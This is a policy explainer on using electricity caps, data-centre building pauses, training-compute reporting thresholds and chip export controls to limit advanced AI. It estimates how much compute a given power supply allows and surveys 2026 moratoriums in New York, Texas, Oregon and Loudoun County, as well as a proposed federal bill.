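# Energy caps, compute reporting rules and cross-border compute controls as limits on advanced AI

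## What do these rules limit, and why electricity and chips?

Advanced AI depends on specialised chips, used tens or hundreds of thousands at a time in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. Governments can try to steer AI by limiting or tracking this physical equipment, with three kinds of rule. An energy cap limits the electricity that a data centre, a company or a country may use for computing. A moratorium, a blunter version of the cap, temporarily halts the approval or building of new data centres. A compute reporting rule requires a developer to tell a regulator about any training run (the process that produces an AI model) above a set size. A cross-border control requires a government licence to send AI chips abroad, and sometimes to rent them over a network to users in another country. Some proposals go further and would forbid training above a fixed size, in one country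 or by treaty.

These rules apply to different steps in making an AI model. Electricity powers chips, which do the very large amount of arithmetic needed to turn data into a model. Models have generally become more capable as the amount of arithmetic has grown. A rule on electricity limits capability only indirectly, because the amount of arithmetic done with a given amount of electricity can vary, and so can the capability gained from that arithmetic.

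### From electricity to AI ability

Electricity use can be measured as power or as energy. Power is the rate of use at a given moment, in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 100 MW data centre running for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). Grid operators worry a good deal about power because wires and substations have to carry the peak. Fuel use and emissions depend on the total energy used.

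An AI chip is a processor built to do a huge number of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia, an American company, leads the market, while Google and Amazon design their own. One such chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. A microwave oven running continuously draws roughly the same amount.

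Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A chip's speed is its FLOP per second (FLOP/s). "Compute" means computing power used for AI, whether measured as a speed or as a running total. To measure stocks of different chips in a common unit, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022.

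Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to produce a model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts it at around 10^26 FLOP for recent frontier (leading-edge) models. If everyone on Earth did one operation every second, that many would take about 400 million years. Experiments are the trial runs, tests of new methods and abandoned models that come before the final training run. Companies use many times as much compute on experiments as on final runs, which accounted for less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

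Inference means running the finished model to answer users, and it may be the largest use. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates as high as 80 to 90% of AI computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collects some older company figures that also put inference at more than half: 80 to 90% from Nvidia, 90% from Amazon's cloud business, and 60% of machine-learning energy use at Google from 2019 to 2021. These company figures all predate ChatGPT, so the present split is uncertain. The split matters for policy because a rule keyed to the size of a final training run doesn't limit experiments or inference, whereas a limit on a site's electricity constrains all three uses and lets the operator choose which to cut.

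The link between compute and ability rests on scaling laws. For a given type of model, prediction error falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and model size. The relation is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same fraction. Developers have responded by using far more compute. The amount behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010, by the count that Sastry and colleagues use, and grew some 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chips' performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so much of the growth came from spending on larger clusters. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), quotes an analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth to more chips, 33% to longer training runs and 27% to better chips.

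Compute is only loosely linked to ability, for two reasons. Scaling laws predict a model's overall error well, but a particular skill can appear with little warning. Methods also improve, which researchers call algorithmic progress, so developers can reach the same ability with less compute, and a fixed number of FLOP yields more ability as time passes.

### What a 100 MW site can train

Take a 100 MW data centre that devotes all its chips to one training run for 100 days. Assume that each H100-equivalent needs 1 kilowatt (kW), including its share of cooling, and that it does 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak. Assume also 40% utilisation, meaning that the run achieves 40% of that peak, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Then:

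- Chips: 100 MW ÷ 1 kW = 100,000 H100-equivalents.
- Working speed: 100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
- Training compute: 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Energy: 100 MW × 2,400 hours = 240,000 MWh, or 240 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

The run passes 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, in just under three days. After about 29 days, it passes 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

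The assumed speed is close to the H100's specification. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the chip at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at its rated 700 watts. The assumed power of one kilowatt per chip is too low for actual H100s. Nvidia's eight-chip server draws 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip before any cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* multiplies the power of the computing hardware by 1.2 to 1.4 to get the power of the whole facility, which brings each H100 to between 1.5 and 1.8 kW. A 100 MW site would therefore hold only about 56,000 to 65,000 H100s and would take 44 to 52 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

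Newer chips make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, runs about 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, using Nvidia's later B200 and B300 chips. That is 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent without cooling and 1.0 to 1.2 kW with it. One kilowatt each is therefore a fair round number for a site built today. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might find hidden AI chips, uses the same ratio.

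Epoch AI estimates that leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so a fixed limit in megawatts permits more compute every year. An operator who replaces a site's chips after two years roughly doubles the site's compute on the same power. Halving the number of bits in each operation also roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a run in 8-bit arithmetic would accumulate FLOP about twice as fast as the 16-bit run assumed here.

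### Why compute is easier to govern than data or ideas

The general case for governing AI through compute comes from Sastry and colleagues, 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They compare compute with the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. A government could in principle try to control any of these. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes them, anyone can easily copy them, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. People's skills are hard to measure (a citation count is a poor guide to what a researcher can build), and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control people.

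Chips are different because they are physical objects. A large cluster needs a big building, heavy cooling equipment, a grid connection and permits, all of which leave traces. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking. Sastry and colleagues call these properties detectability, excludability and quantifiability, and add a fourth, the concentration of the supply chain.

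A handful of companies supply nearly all advanced AI chips and their key components, so a government with influence over those companies has influence over almost the whole supply. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also controls nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

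Some of these chokepoints are more specific to AI than others. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic silicon. An official who tracked packages or memory stacks would therefore mostly be tracking AI chips, whereas silicon wafers mostly go into other products, such as phone processors. The concentration is also incomplete because Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under US export controls, builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. It made roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

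These rules act on the inputs to AI, whereas regulators of most products act on the harmful use or the faulty item. Sastry and colleagues argue that the usual approach would not be enough for the most severe risks. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so copies are hard to find once they spread, and a thief can steal a model whose developer never released it. A model might also do harm well beyond the place where it runs, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. Training is the stage at which the activity is still large and easy to notice.

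The argument depends on the premise that dangerous ability needs a lot of compute, and the same paper lists reasons to doubt that premise. Algorithmic progress and better hardware weaken it over time, and a small specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, may be dangerous at modest scale. Detectability has limits too, because an operator can put chips underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite image of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing. The paper also warns that compute rules could invade privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and it recommends leaving small-scale computing alone. Its authors disagree about which policies, if any, are desirable. The four properties therefore support the claim that such rules are feasible, but they don't establish whether the rules are wise.

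Electricity is a less precise way to control AI than chips are. In *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model*, Gao, Mittal and colleagues (2025) add energy to the usual list of AI's inputs because governments already approve, restrict or modify energy projects, and so can influence AI without creating a new means of control. Governments do already have this authority, and electricity use is easy to meter. But a meter can't distinguish a training run from video streaming. Electricity also has no chokepoint comparable to ASML in chipmaking, because thousands of power stations supply it. A developer short of grid power can also install gas turbines on its own land, as Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX) did in Memphis.

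### Whose problem each rule is meant to solve

Most limits on data-centre electricity respond to local complaints, not to the dangers of AI. The complaints arise because data centres cluster. They may reach only 3 to 4% of world electricity demand by 2030, but Tanner and colleagues put their share of local demand at 42% in Frankfurt and nearly 80% in Dublin. Residents fear that they will pay for the new power lines and plants, and the evidence on that is mixed. Ostrovsky reports that US states dense with data centres often saw smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states jumped 76% in early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to the building of data centres. Residents also complain about water use and air pollution. US data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons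 of water in 2023, and nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in neighbourhoods near the Memphis turbines.

Reporting rules are meant to improve safety. Before they existed, the US government typically learned of a new frontier model when the public did. Export controls are meant to protect national security. The United States imposed its October 2022 controls on AI chips to slow China's technological and, above all, military progress.

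| Kind of rule | What it acts on | Unit | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy cap or moratorium | Electricity supply and buildings | MW, MWh, permits | Power bills, water, air quality, climate |
| Compute reporting rule | The training run, sometimes the cluster | FLOP, FLOP/s | Safety |
| Cross-border control | Sale, shipment or rental of chips | Chip performance and quantity | National security |
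| Compute cap (proposed) | The training run or the cluster | FLOP, FLOP/s | Safety |

Whether a rule succeeds depends on its aim. A rule meant to protect household bills has worked if a developer builds its own power plant and pays for its own grid connection, even if the site has as much compute as it would have had without the rule. An export control can fully succeed while the same chips train the same model in the country that made them. A cap meant to prevent a dangerous model fails if the training run happens anywhere. A rule can also slow AI unintentionally, which is one reason to judge each rule by its effect on compute as well as its stated purpose.

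### How much electricity and compute there is

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a million MWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) update *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). World consumption that year was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of it. The agency projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3%. AI accounts for much of the growth. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. It also thinks shortages of chips, memory and grid equipment have made the scenarios with the fastest near-term growth less likely.

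Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the total capacity of AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. These data centres would use about 260 TWh a year if they always ran at full capacity, but they do not, so actual consumption is lower.

In September 2026 the largest single site was Colossus 2, at 946 MW. By early November Epoch AI ranked a site in New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic share, first at about 1,037 MW, with Colossus 2 second and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, third at 824 MW. These figures cover only computing hardware, not cooling. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

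By the earlier arithmetic, Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents would pass 10^26 FLOP in under three days if they all worked on one model. They do not, because three companies use the site. Epoch AI calculates that since mid-2024 the record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Those rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, and the ratio between them almost exactly matches the 40% yearly gain in work per watt.

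According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Decisions about power lines and building permits in a few American states therefore affect a large part of the world's supply.

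## How are governments already limiting data centres and their electricity?

Governments limit data centres in five main ways. They halt new building, restrict connections to the grid, make large sites cut their load when electricity runs short, set efficiency standards, and require operators to report their electricity use. Few of these rules are energy caps in the strict sense. Most take effect when a developer asks for a permit or a connection, and they leave existing sites running.

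Halts have spread fastest, mainly in the United States and in 2026. By August, local governments there had enacted more than 530 laws that ban or restrict data centres, according to a count by the news site Heatmap cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*. The table lists the main American halts and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Trigger | Duration | Stated aim | Status |
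|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Executive Order 62 | 50 MW | Until the state completes an environmental review | Keep grid costs off household bills | In force since July |
| New York, legislature's bill | 20 MW | One year | Bills, environment, labour standards | Awaiting the governor's decision |
| Maine, legislature's bill | 20 MW | 18 months | Time to write rules | Vetoed in April |
| Oregon, permit pause | New or expanding sites that need air or water permits | Until July 2027 | Time to write rules | In force since October |
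| Texas, grid pause | 75 MW | Open-ended | Audit of power, water and local effects | No public sign of an end |
| Texas, permit freeze | Data-centre projects that need environmental permits | Eight weeks | Same audit | Ended in November |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | New applications | 12 months | Study of grid and neighbourhoods | Approved in November |
| New Mexico, planned halt | "Large-scale" sites, no figure yet | Perhaps 18 months | Time to write rules | Promised for January 2027 |
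| Federal moratorium bill | AI use "at scale", or over 20 MW with AI-type equipment | Until Congress passes AI laws | AI safety, jobs, bills, climate | Introduced, not enacted |

### Statewide halts

New York's halt, the first statewide one in the country, is an executive order, not a statute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on July 14, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk's briefing *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the state's environmental regulator must shelve every application for a discretionary permit to build or expand a data centre that can draw 50 MW or more, unless it had already declared the application complete. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It doesn't affect local permits or state permits that involve no discretion.

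The pause ends when another state agency files a final environmental review of the industry. Hochul has spoken of a pause of about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as the law firm Foley points out in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order's stated rationale is that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for the grid upgrades that large users need. In May 2026, nearly 12 GW of data-centre requests were waiting for a connection in the state. More than 8 GW of that had joined the queue in 2025.

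A size threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, and Davis Polk suggests that clients consider doing so. Splitting one campus into several smaller buildings would not avoid the threshold, because the order counts facilities on adjoining land together. But a developer could still build a single 49 MW site, which could hold about 49,000 H100-equivalents at one kilowatt each.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4, with a threshold of 20 MW. National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* describes a one-year halt on new permits that spares projects already under construction. The bill's permanent rules would require large sites to pay for all the grid upgrades and any electricity price rises they cause, and sites of 5 MW or more to buy a growing share of renewable power. The state would have 18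 months to report on the industry's environmental effects, so the halt could expire before the state finishes the report that later rules would draw on. Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order.

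Maine nearly acted first, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the legislature's 18-month halt on data centres in April (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). Mills argued that the bill should have exempted one small town's project. Other states, including New Mexico, still use the bill as a model. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* reports that legislators there have floated an 18-month halt, and that the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, has promised to order a pause on her first day in office. A separate bill would make large sites pay their own energy costs and use clean energy. One of its drafters thinks writing the detailed rules could take 18 to 24 months, which could be longer than the halt.

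Oregon imposed a near-total halt on data centre development in two steps. In September 2026 Governor Tina Kotek stopped state agencies from leasing or selling state land for data centres. In October she told the environmental regulator to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding sites until July 2027. Most large data centres can't be built without those permits, even on private land, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). Kotek wants time for an advisory committee to report and for the legislature to act in its 2027 session.

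The costs of the Oregon pause are so far mostly forecasts. Umatilla, a small city with four working data centres, declared an emergency over about $6 million of expected revenue. It estimated that the pause put more than $5 billion of private investment at risk and could delay some projects by over two years, according to TechRadar's *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban*. These figures come from a city that wants the governor to change the policy. Its existing services and reserves are unaffected. The order on state land also had a seemingly unintended effect, as the state's transport department paused 20 applications to lay fibre-optic cable (D'Attaray, 2026, *Oregon Governor's New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects*).

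### Counties and cities

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that most states now have at least one city or county that has moved to pause data centre construction, and that most of these measures are pauses while officials write standards, not bans. This is partly for legal reasons. The county attorney in Loudoun County, Virginia, advised that an indefinite halt would be illegal, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County supervisors advance 12-month data center moratorium*. Officials in Sanford and Lee County, North Carolina, decided against any moratorium because they feared a "legal quagmire", and tightened their development rules instead.

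Loudoun is the most important of the local cases. It has more than 250 data centres, which make up 38% of its tax base. On November 17 its supervisors voted to delay approvals for new data centres and electrical substations. *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) gives the length as 12 months, while FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* gives it as ten. Some developers with zoning applications in progress may still proceed after a case-by-case review. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, warned that developers could sue. The county earns over a billion dollars a year from data centres and has strong reasons to let building resume, so its decision to pause suggests that local opinion has shifted considerably.

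Local governments have less power over electricity than over land. Durham County, North Carolina, adopted a nine-month moratorium in August 2026 that exempts buildings under 100,000 square feet if they recirculate their cooling water and have no diesel generators. One commissioner, Larissa Williamson, said the county would struggle to check whether operators used only as much electricity as they had certified, because it has no enforcement powers over electricity use, though she added that she was no expert (WHQR, *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers*, 2026). Her point helps to explain why counties regulate floor area, cooling and generators, which an inspector can see, and leave electricity use to utilities and states.

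### What earlier pauses abroad turned into

Singapore and the Netherlands have already been through a pause and out the other side. In both, the pause gave way to selective permission.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because land and electricity were scarce. The sector used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. When the government lifted the pause in 2022, it invited bids for a small amount of capacity and required a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or better. PUE is a site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, so a perfect score is 1.0. The government awarded about 80 MW to four bidders in 2023 and announced plans for at least 300 MW more in 2024. Of the measures here, this comes closest to a national energy cap, because the government decides how many megawatts to release. Meanwhile, developers built heavily across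 the border in Johor, Malaysia.

The Dutch government took a narrower approach. In February 2022 it blocked new data centres that covered more than 10 hectares and also had a grid connection of 70 MW or more, saying they took up too much land and renewable power. The block was due to last nine months, but the government then turned it into a lasting planning rule, with exceptions for two areas in the north that already hosted such sites. Local authorities continued to decide on smaller data centres.

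American pauses are too recent for anyone to know how they will end. The two foreign cases suggest that the conditions that follow a pause may have a more lasting effect than the pause itself. Legislators in New York and New Mexico are also arguing about these conditions.

### Limits on grid connection and duties to cut load

A data centre with every permit still needs electricity. Grid operators can refuse or delay its connection, which can be more restrictive than a halt on construction.

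Texas paused both grid approvals and environmental permits for data centres. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* distinguishes the two pauses, which many news reports treated as one. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections. In response, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first group study of large power users and stopped approving data centres of 75 MW or more to switch on. On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. Permits resumed on November 16, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's audit reports are due on December 10.

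During the permit freeze, an automated web portal went on approving stormwater permits for a month, including for OpenAI and Amazon projects, until watchdog groups noticed. The regulator then suspended 17 permits and shut the portal down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits*. The first data-centre permit after the freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause after she takes office in January.

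The freeze also delayed less construction than the headlines suggested. The 1,800 "halted projects" in news reports were requests in ERCOT's queue, and developers often file several requests for one project and build at most one. The requests total more than 474 GW, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. When ERCOT sorted the queue in September, it placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 GW from the group study.

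Texas had already passed a more permanent rule in 2025, Senate Bill 6, which covers new users of 75 MW or more. Applicants must prove that they control a site, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. They must also accept disconnection in a grid emergency (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). This is meant to keep homes and hospitals supplied when power runs short. An operator would lose some hours of computing in a bad year, rather than the whole site as it would if refused a connection. Regulators were still working out a standard connection contract under the law in November 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how the law works when the grid is under strain.

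Ireland has the longest experience with grid limits. In November 2021 its energy regulator told grid operators to judge each data-centre application on whether the local network was already strained, whether the site would bring its own generation, and whether it could cut its demand on request. In practice, new connections around Dublin almost stopped. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, largely because sites with older contracts used more of the capacity they had already secured. A limit on new connections can therefore take years to affect total consumption. In December 2025 the regulator set conditions for connecting new sites. They must provide generation or storage that matches their demand, and eventually meet 80% of their annual use from renewable sources.

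### Efficiency standards and reporting duties

China regulates how efficiently data centres use electricity. A 2024 government plan, meant to save energy and cut emissions while the industry grows, called for an average PUE below 1.5 across the country's data centres by the end of 2025. New large sites were to reach 1.25 or better, or 1.2 in regions the state has designated as computing hubs. Such a standard doesn't limit computing, and a site that improves its PUE from 1.5 to 1.25 can run 20% more computing equipment on the same supply.

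The European Union has the broadest reporting duty. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres whose computing equipment draws at least 500 kW must report their energy and water use, waste heat and share of renewable power each year. The first reports were due in September 2024. This threshold covers sites a hundred times smaller than those covered by New York's order. The duty serves energy policy, and operators do not have to report what the computers are used for.

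The United States has no equivalent national duty. The Clean Cloud Act, which Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman introduced in 2025, would require federal agencies to collect electricity data from sites with more than 100 kW of computing equipment. It would also charge those sites for emissions above a limit that falls to zero by 2035. The bill aims to cut emissions and protect other customers from higher bills. In Illinois, the POWER Act would require data centres to report their energy and water use, but talks broke down in the legislature's autumn session. CBS News' *Data center inaction* reports that negotiators hope to have new text by December 18. They disagree about backup diesel generators and about how flexible a site's electricity demand must be.

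### Voters and the companies' pledge

Public opinion has turned against data centres, but it is less clear that the issue decides elections. In March, an official at the National League of Cities told the trade publication Broadband Breakfast that about a third of Americans support data centres, and he named electricity costs as a key reason for the low support. In New York, voters backed Hochul's pause by two to one in an August poll by Siena University. In September, 63% said they would not want a data centre in their part of the state after the pause expires. Hochul had ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" in May, but by October she had made the pause the centrepiece of her re-election campaign. Yet only 2% of likely voters named AI data centres as their most important issue in a Quinnipiac poll that October, against 22% for the economy, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted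 a data center pause* (2026).

In Texas, Hinojosa beat Abbott on November 3 after campaigning for a longer pause. Abbott had imposed two pauses of his own by then, so the result doesn't show how much the issue affected the vote, but officials in both parties now see some advantage in being tough on data centres. At least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium in October.

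In response to complaints about electricity bills, several large AI companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary pledge at the White House in March 2026. They agreed to supply or pay for the new power their data centres need and to pay for the grid upgrades that go with it. The pledge does not limit how much they build.

### The federal bill that ties a building halt to AI safety

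Unlike the state and local halts, one bill in Congress would stop data centre construction largely because of AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced it in March 2026. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity".

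Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would classify a site as an AI data centre based on either its use or its equipment. A site qualifies by use if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It qualifies by equipment if its capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it can either deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid. A rack holding two of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers would exceed 20 kW. The equipment test is clever because an official could apply it by looking at wiring and pipes, without knowing what the chips were computing, but it would also cover some scientific supercomputers.

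The halt would go further than any state's. Work could not "commence or proceed", so construction would have to stop even at half-finished sites, which the New York legislature's bill exempts. The ban also covers upgrades to existing data centres. It is unclear from the text whether fitting newer chips counts as an upgrade. If it does, the bill would block the easiest way to get more compute from a fixed supply of electricity.

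There is no end date. The halt would continue until Congress passed laws that did all of the following, and expressly ended it:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them from their jobs.
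- New data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and nearby communities can reject them.

Only the first of these concerns the safety of AI models. To restart construction, Congress would also have to settle labour policy, climate policy and the distribution of AI profits, so the halt is much harder to lift than its description as temporary suggests.

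The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for use in AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The sponsors presumably worry that development would otherwise move abroad. Hardly any country, allies included, would qualify today, because the comparable laws must include approval before release and the sharing of AI wealth. The Secretary of Energy could enforce the bill through subpoenas and site inspections, and would publish quarterly reports on each site's energy use, water use and emissions.

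The bill's prospects are poor. In March, the Associated Press judged that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by PBS, 2026). Fetterman, who had co-sponsored the Clean Cloud Act, rejected this bill, saying "A moratorium is China First" (*Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The House version followed in June with nine cosponsors. That month Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, unexpectedly endorsed a national halt. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, did not endorse one, and few colleagues followed Pallone (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its current session ends in early January 2027, the bill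 will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

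## How far would an energy cap or building freeze reduce the compute available for AI?

If a worldwide cap froze AI's electricity use today, there would be a little over half as much compute after one year as there would be if recent growth continued, and less than a third as much after two years. The limits governments have adopted so far would reduce compute much less, because they mostly apply to new sites in a few places and firms can avoid them in several ways.

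### From megawatts to FLOP

The compute that a given supply of electricity allows is the product of four terms:

compute (FLOP) = power (watts) × efficiency (FLOP per joule) × utilisation × time (seconds)

A joule is one watt for one second, so FLOP per joule is the same as FLOP/s per watt. At the earlier round figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a site can do about 10^12 FLOP per joule, and at 40% utilisation 100 MW yields 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A power cap limits only the power, so a developer who wants a bigger training run can still train for longer, keep the chips busier, or buy more efficient ones.

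Over time, better chips would do the most to weaken a fixed energy cap. Leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so to hold compute constant a regulator would have to divide the cap by 1.4 every year, a cut of about 29%.

| Years after the cap starts | Compute from a fixed 100 MW (start = 1) | Cap that would hold compute constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 1.4 | 71 MW |
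| 2 | 2.0 | 51 MW |
| 3 | 2.7 | 36 MW |
| 5 | 5.4 | 19 MW |

If an operator replaces a quarter of its hardware each year, its fleet will be about 65% as efficient on average as the best available chips, although that average still rises 40% a year once the rotation is under way. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its power use over several years, so its figures can be used to check this estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 GW and 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and 1.9 GW and 1.7 million H100-equivalents two years later. Compute per megawatt therefore rose about 1.8-fold, or roughly a third a year. At that rate, cutting a company's power by 25% a year would hold its compute constant, though the power figures are rounded and the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower.

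The 40% trend may also slow. Part of it came from doing arithmetic with fewer bits, and Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains from that by 2025. If the trend slows, a regulator who had written a fixed 29% yearly cut into law would reduce compute, perhaps unintentionally.

### How much growth a cap would remove

Most of the recent growth in compute has come from using more power. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold and its power use about 9.5-fold. If a cap had held its power use to 0.2 GW throughout that period, the same efficiency gains would have left it with about 180,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1.7 million.

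Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the world's AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. If power were frozen and efficiency rose 40% a year, capacity would grow 1.4-fold a year. It would then be 46% below trend after one year, 71% after two and 84% after three, assuming that the trend would otherwise have continued and that every country complied.

A cap would restrain the use of finished models less than these numbers suggest. The same Epoch AI analysis found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because inference also depends on memory and the links between chips, which have improved too. If the ratio between those growth figures is combined with the 40% trend, a fixed supply of power could serve perhaps 2.5 times as much agent work each year. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims a much larger gain for the company's next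 generation of hardware, up to 30-fold per megawatt on agentic coding. That is a manufacturer's figure for a favourable task, but it also suggests that the same power will support more agent work.

A freeze on new permits, such as New York's, takes longer to have an effect. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, estimates that an American AI data centre needs about 24 months from project approval to first operation, and roughly another year to reach full capacity. A permit freeze would therefore remove little compute in its first two years. The federal bill would have an immediate effect because it would stop work on half-built sites. Colossus 2, for example, was at 1,246 MW by Epoch AI's latest count, and Epoch AI projected in August that it would reach 1,531 MW in early 2027. A permit freeze would probably let the rest go ahead,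 whereas the federal bill would block it.

### What a cap could apply to

A per-site energy cap targets the very large clusters where developers train frontier models. It does not limit the number of sites, and developers can link several with fibre-optic cable for one training run. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, each needing more than 800 MW, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Under a 50 MW cap, the same run would need 200 sites, all exchanging data, so the effect of a site cap depends heavily on its level.

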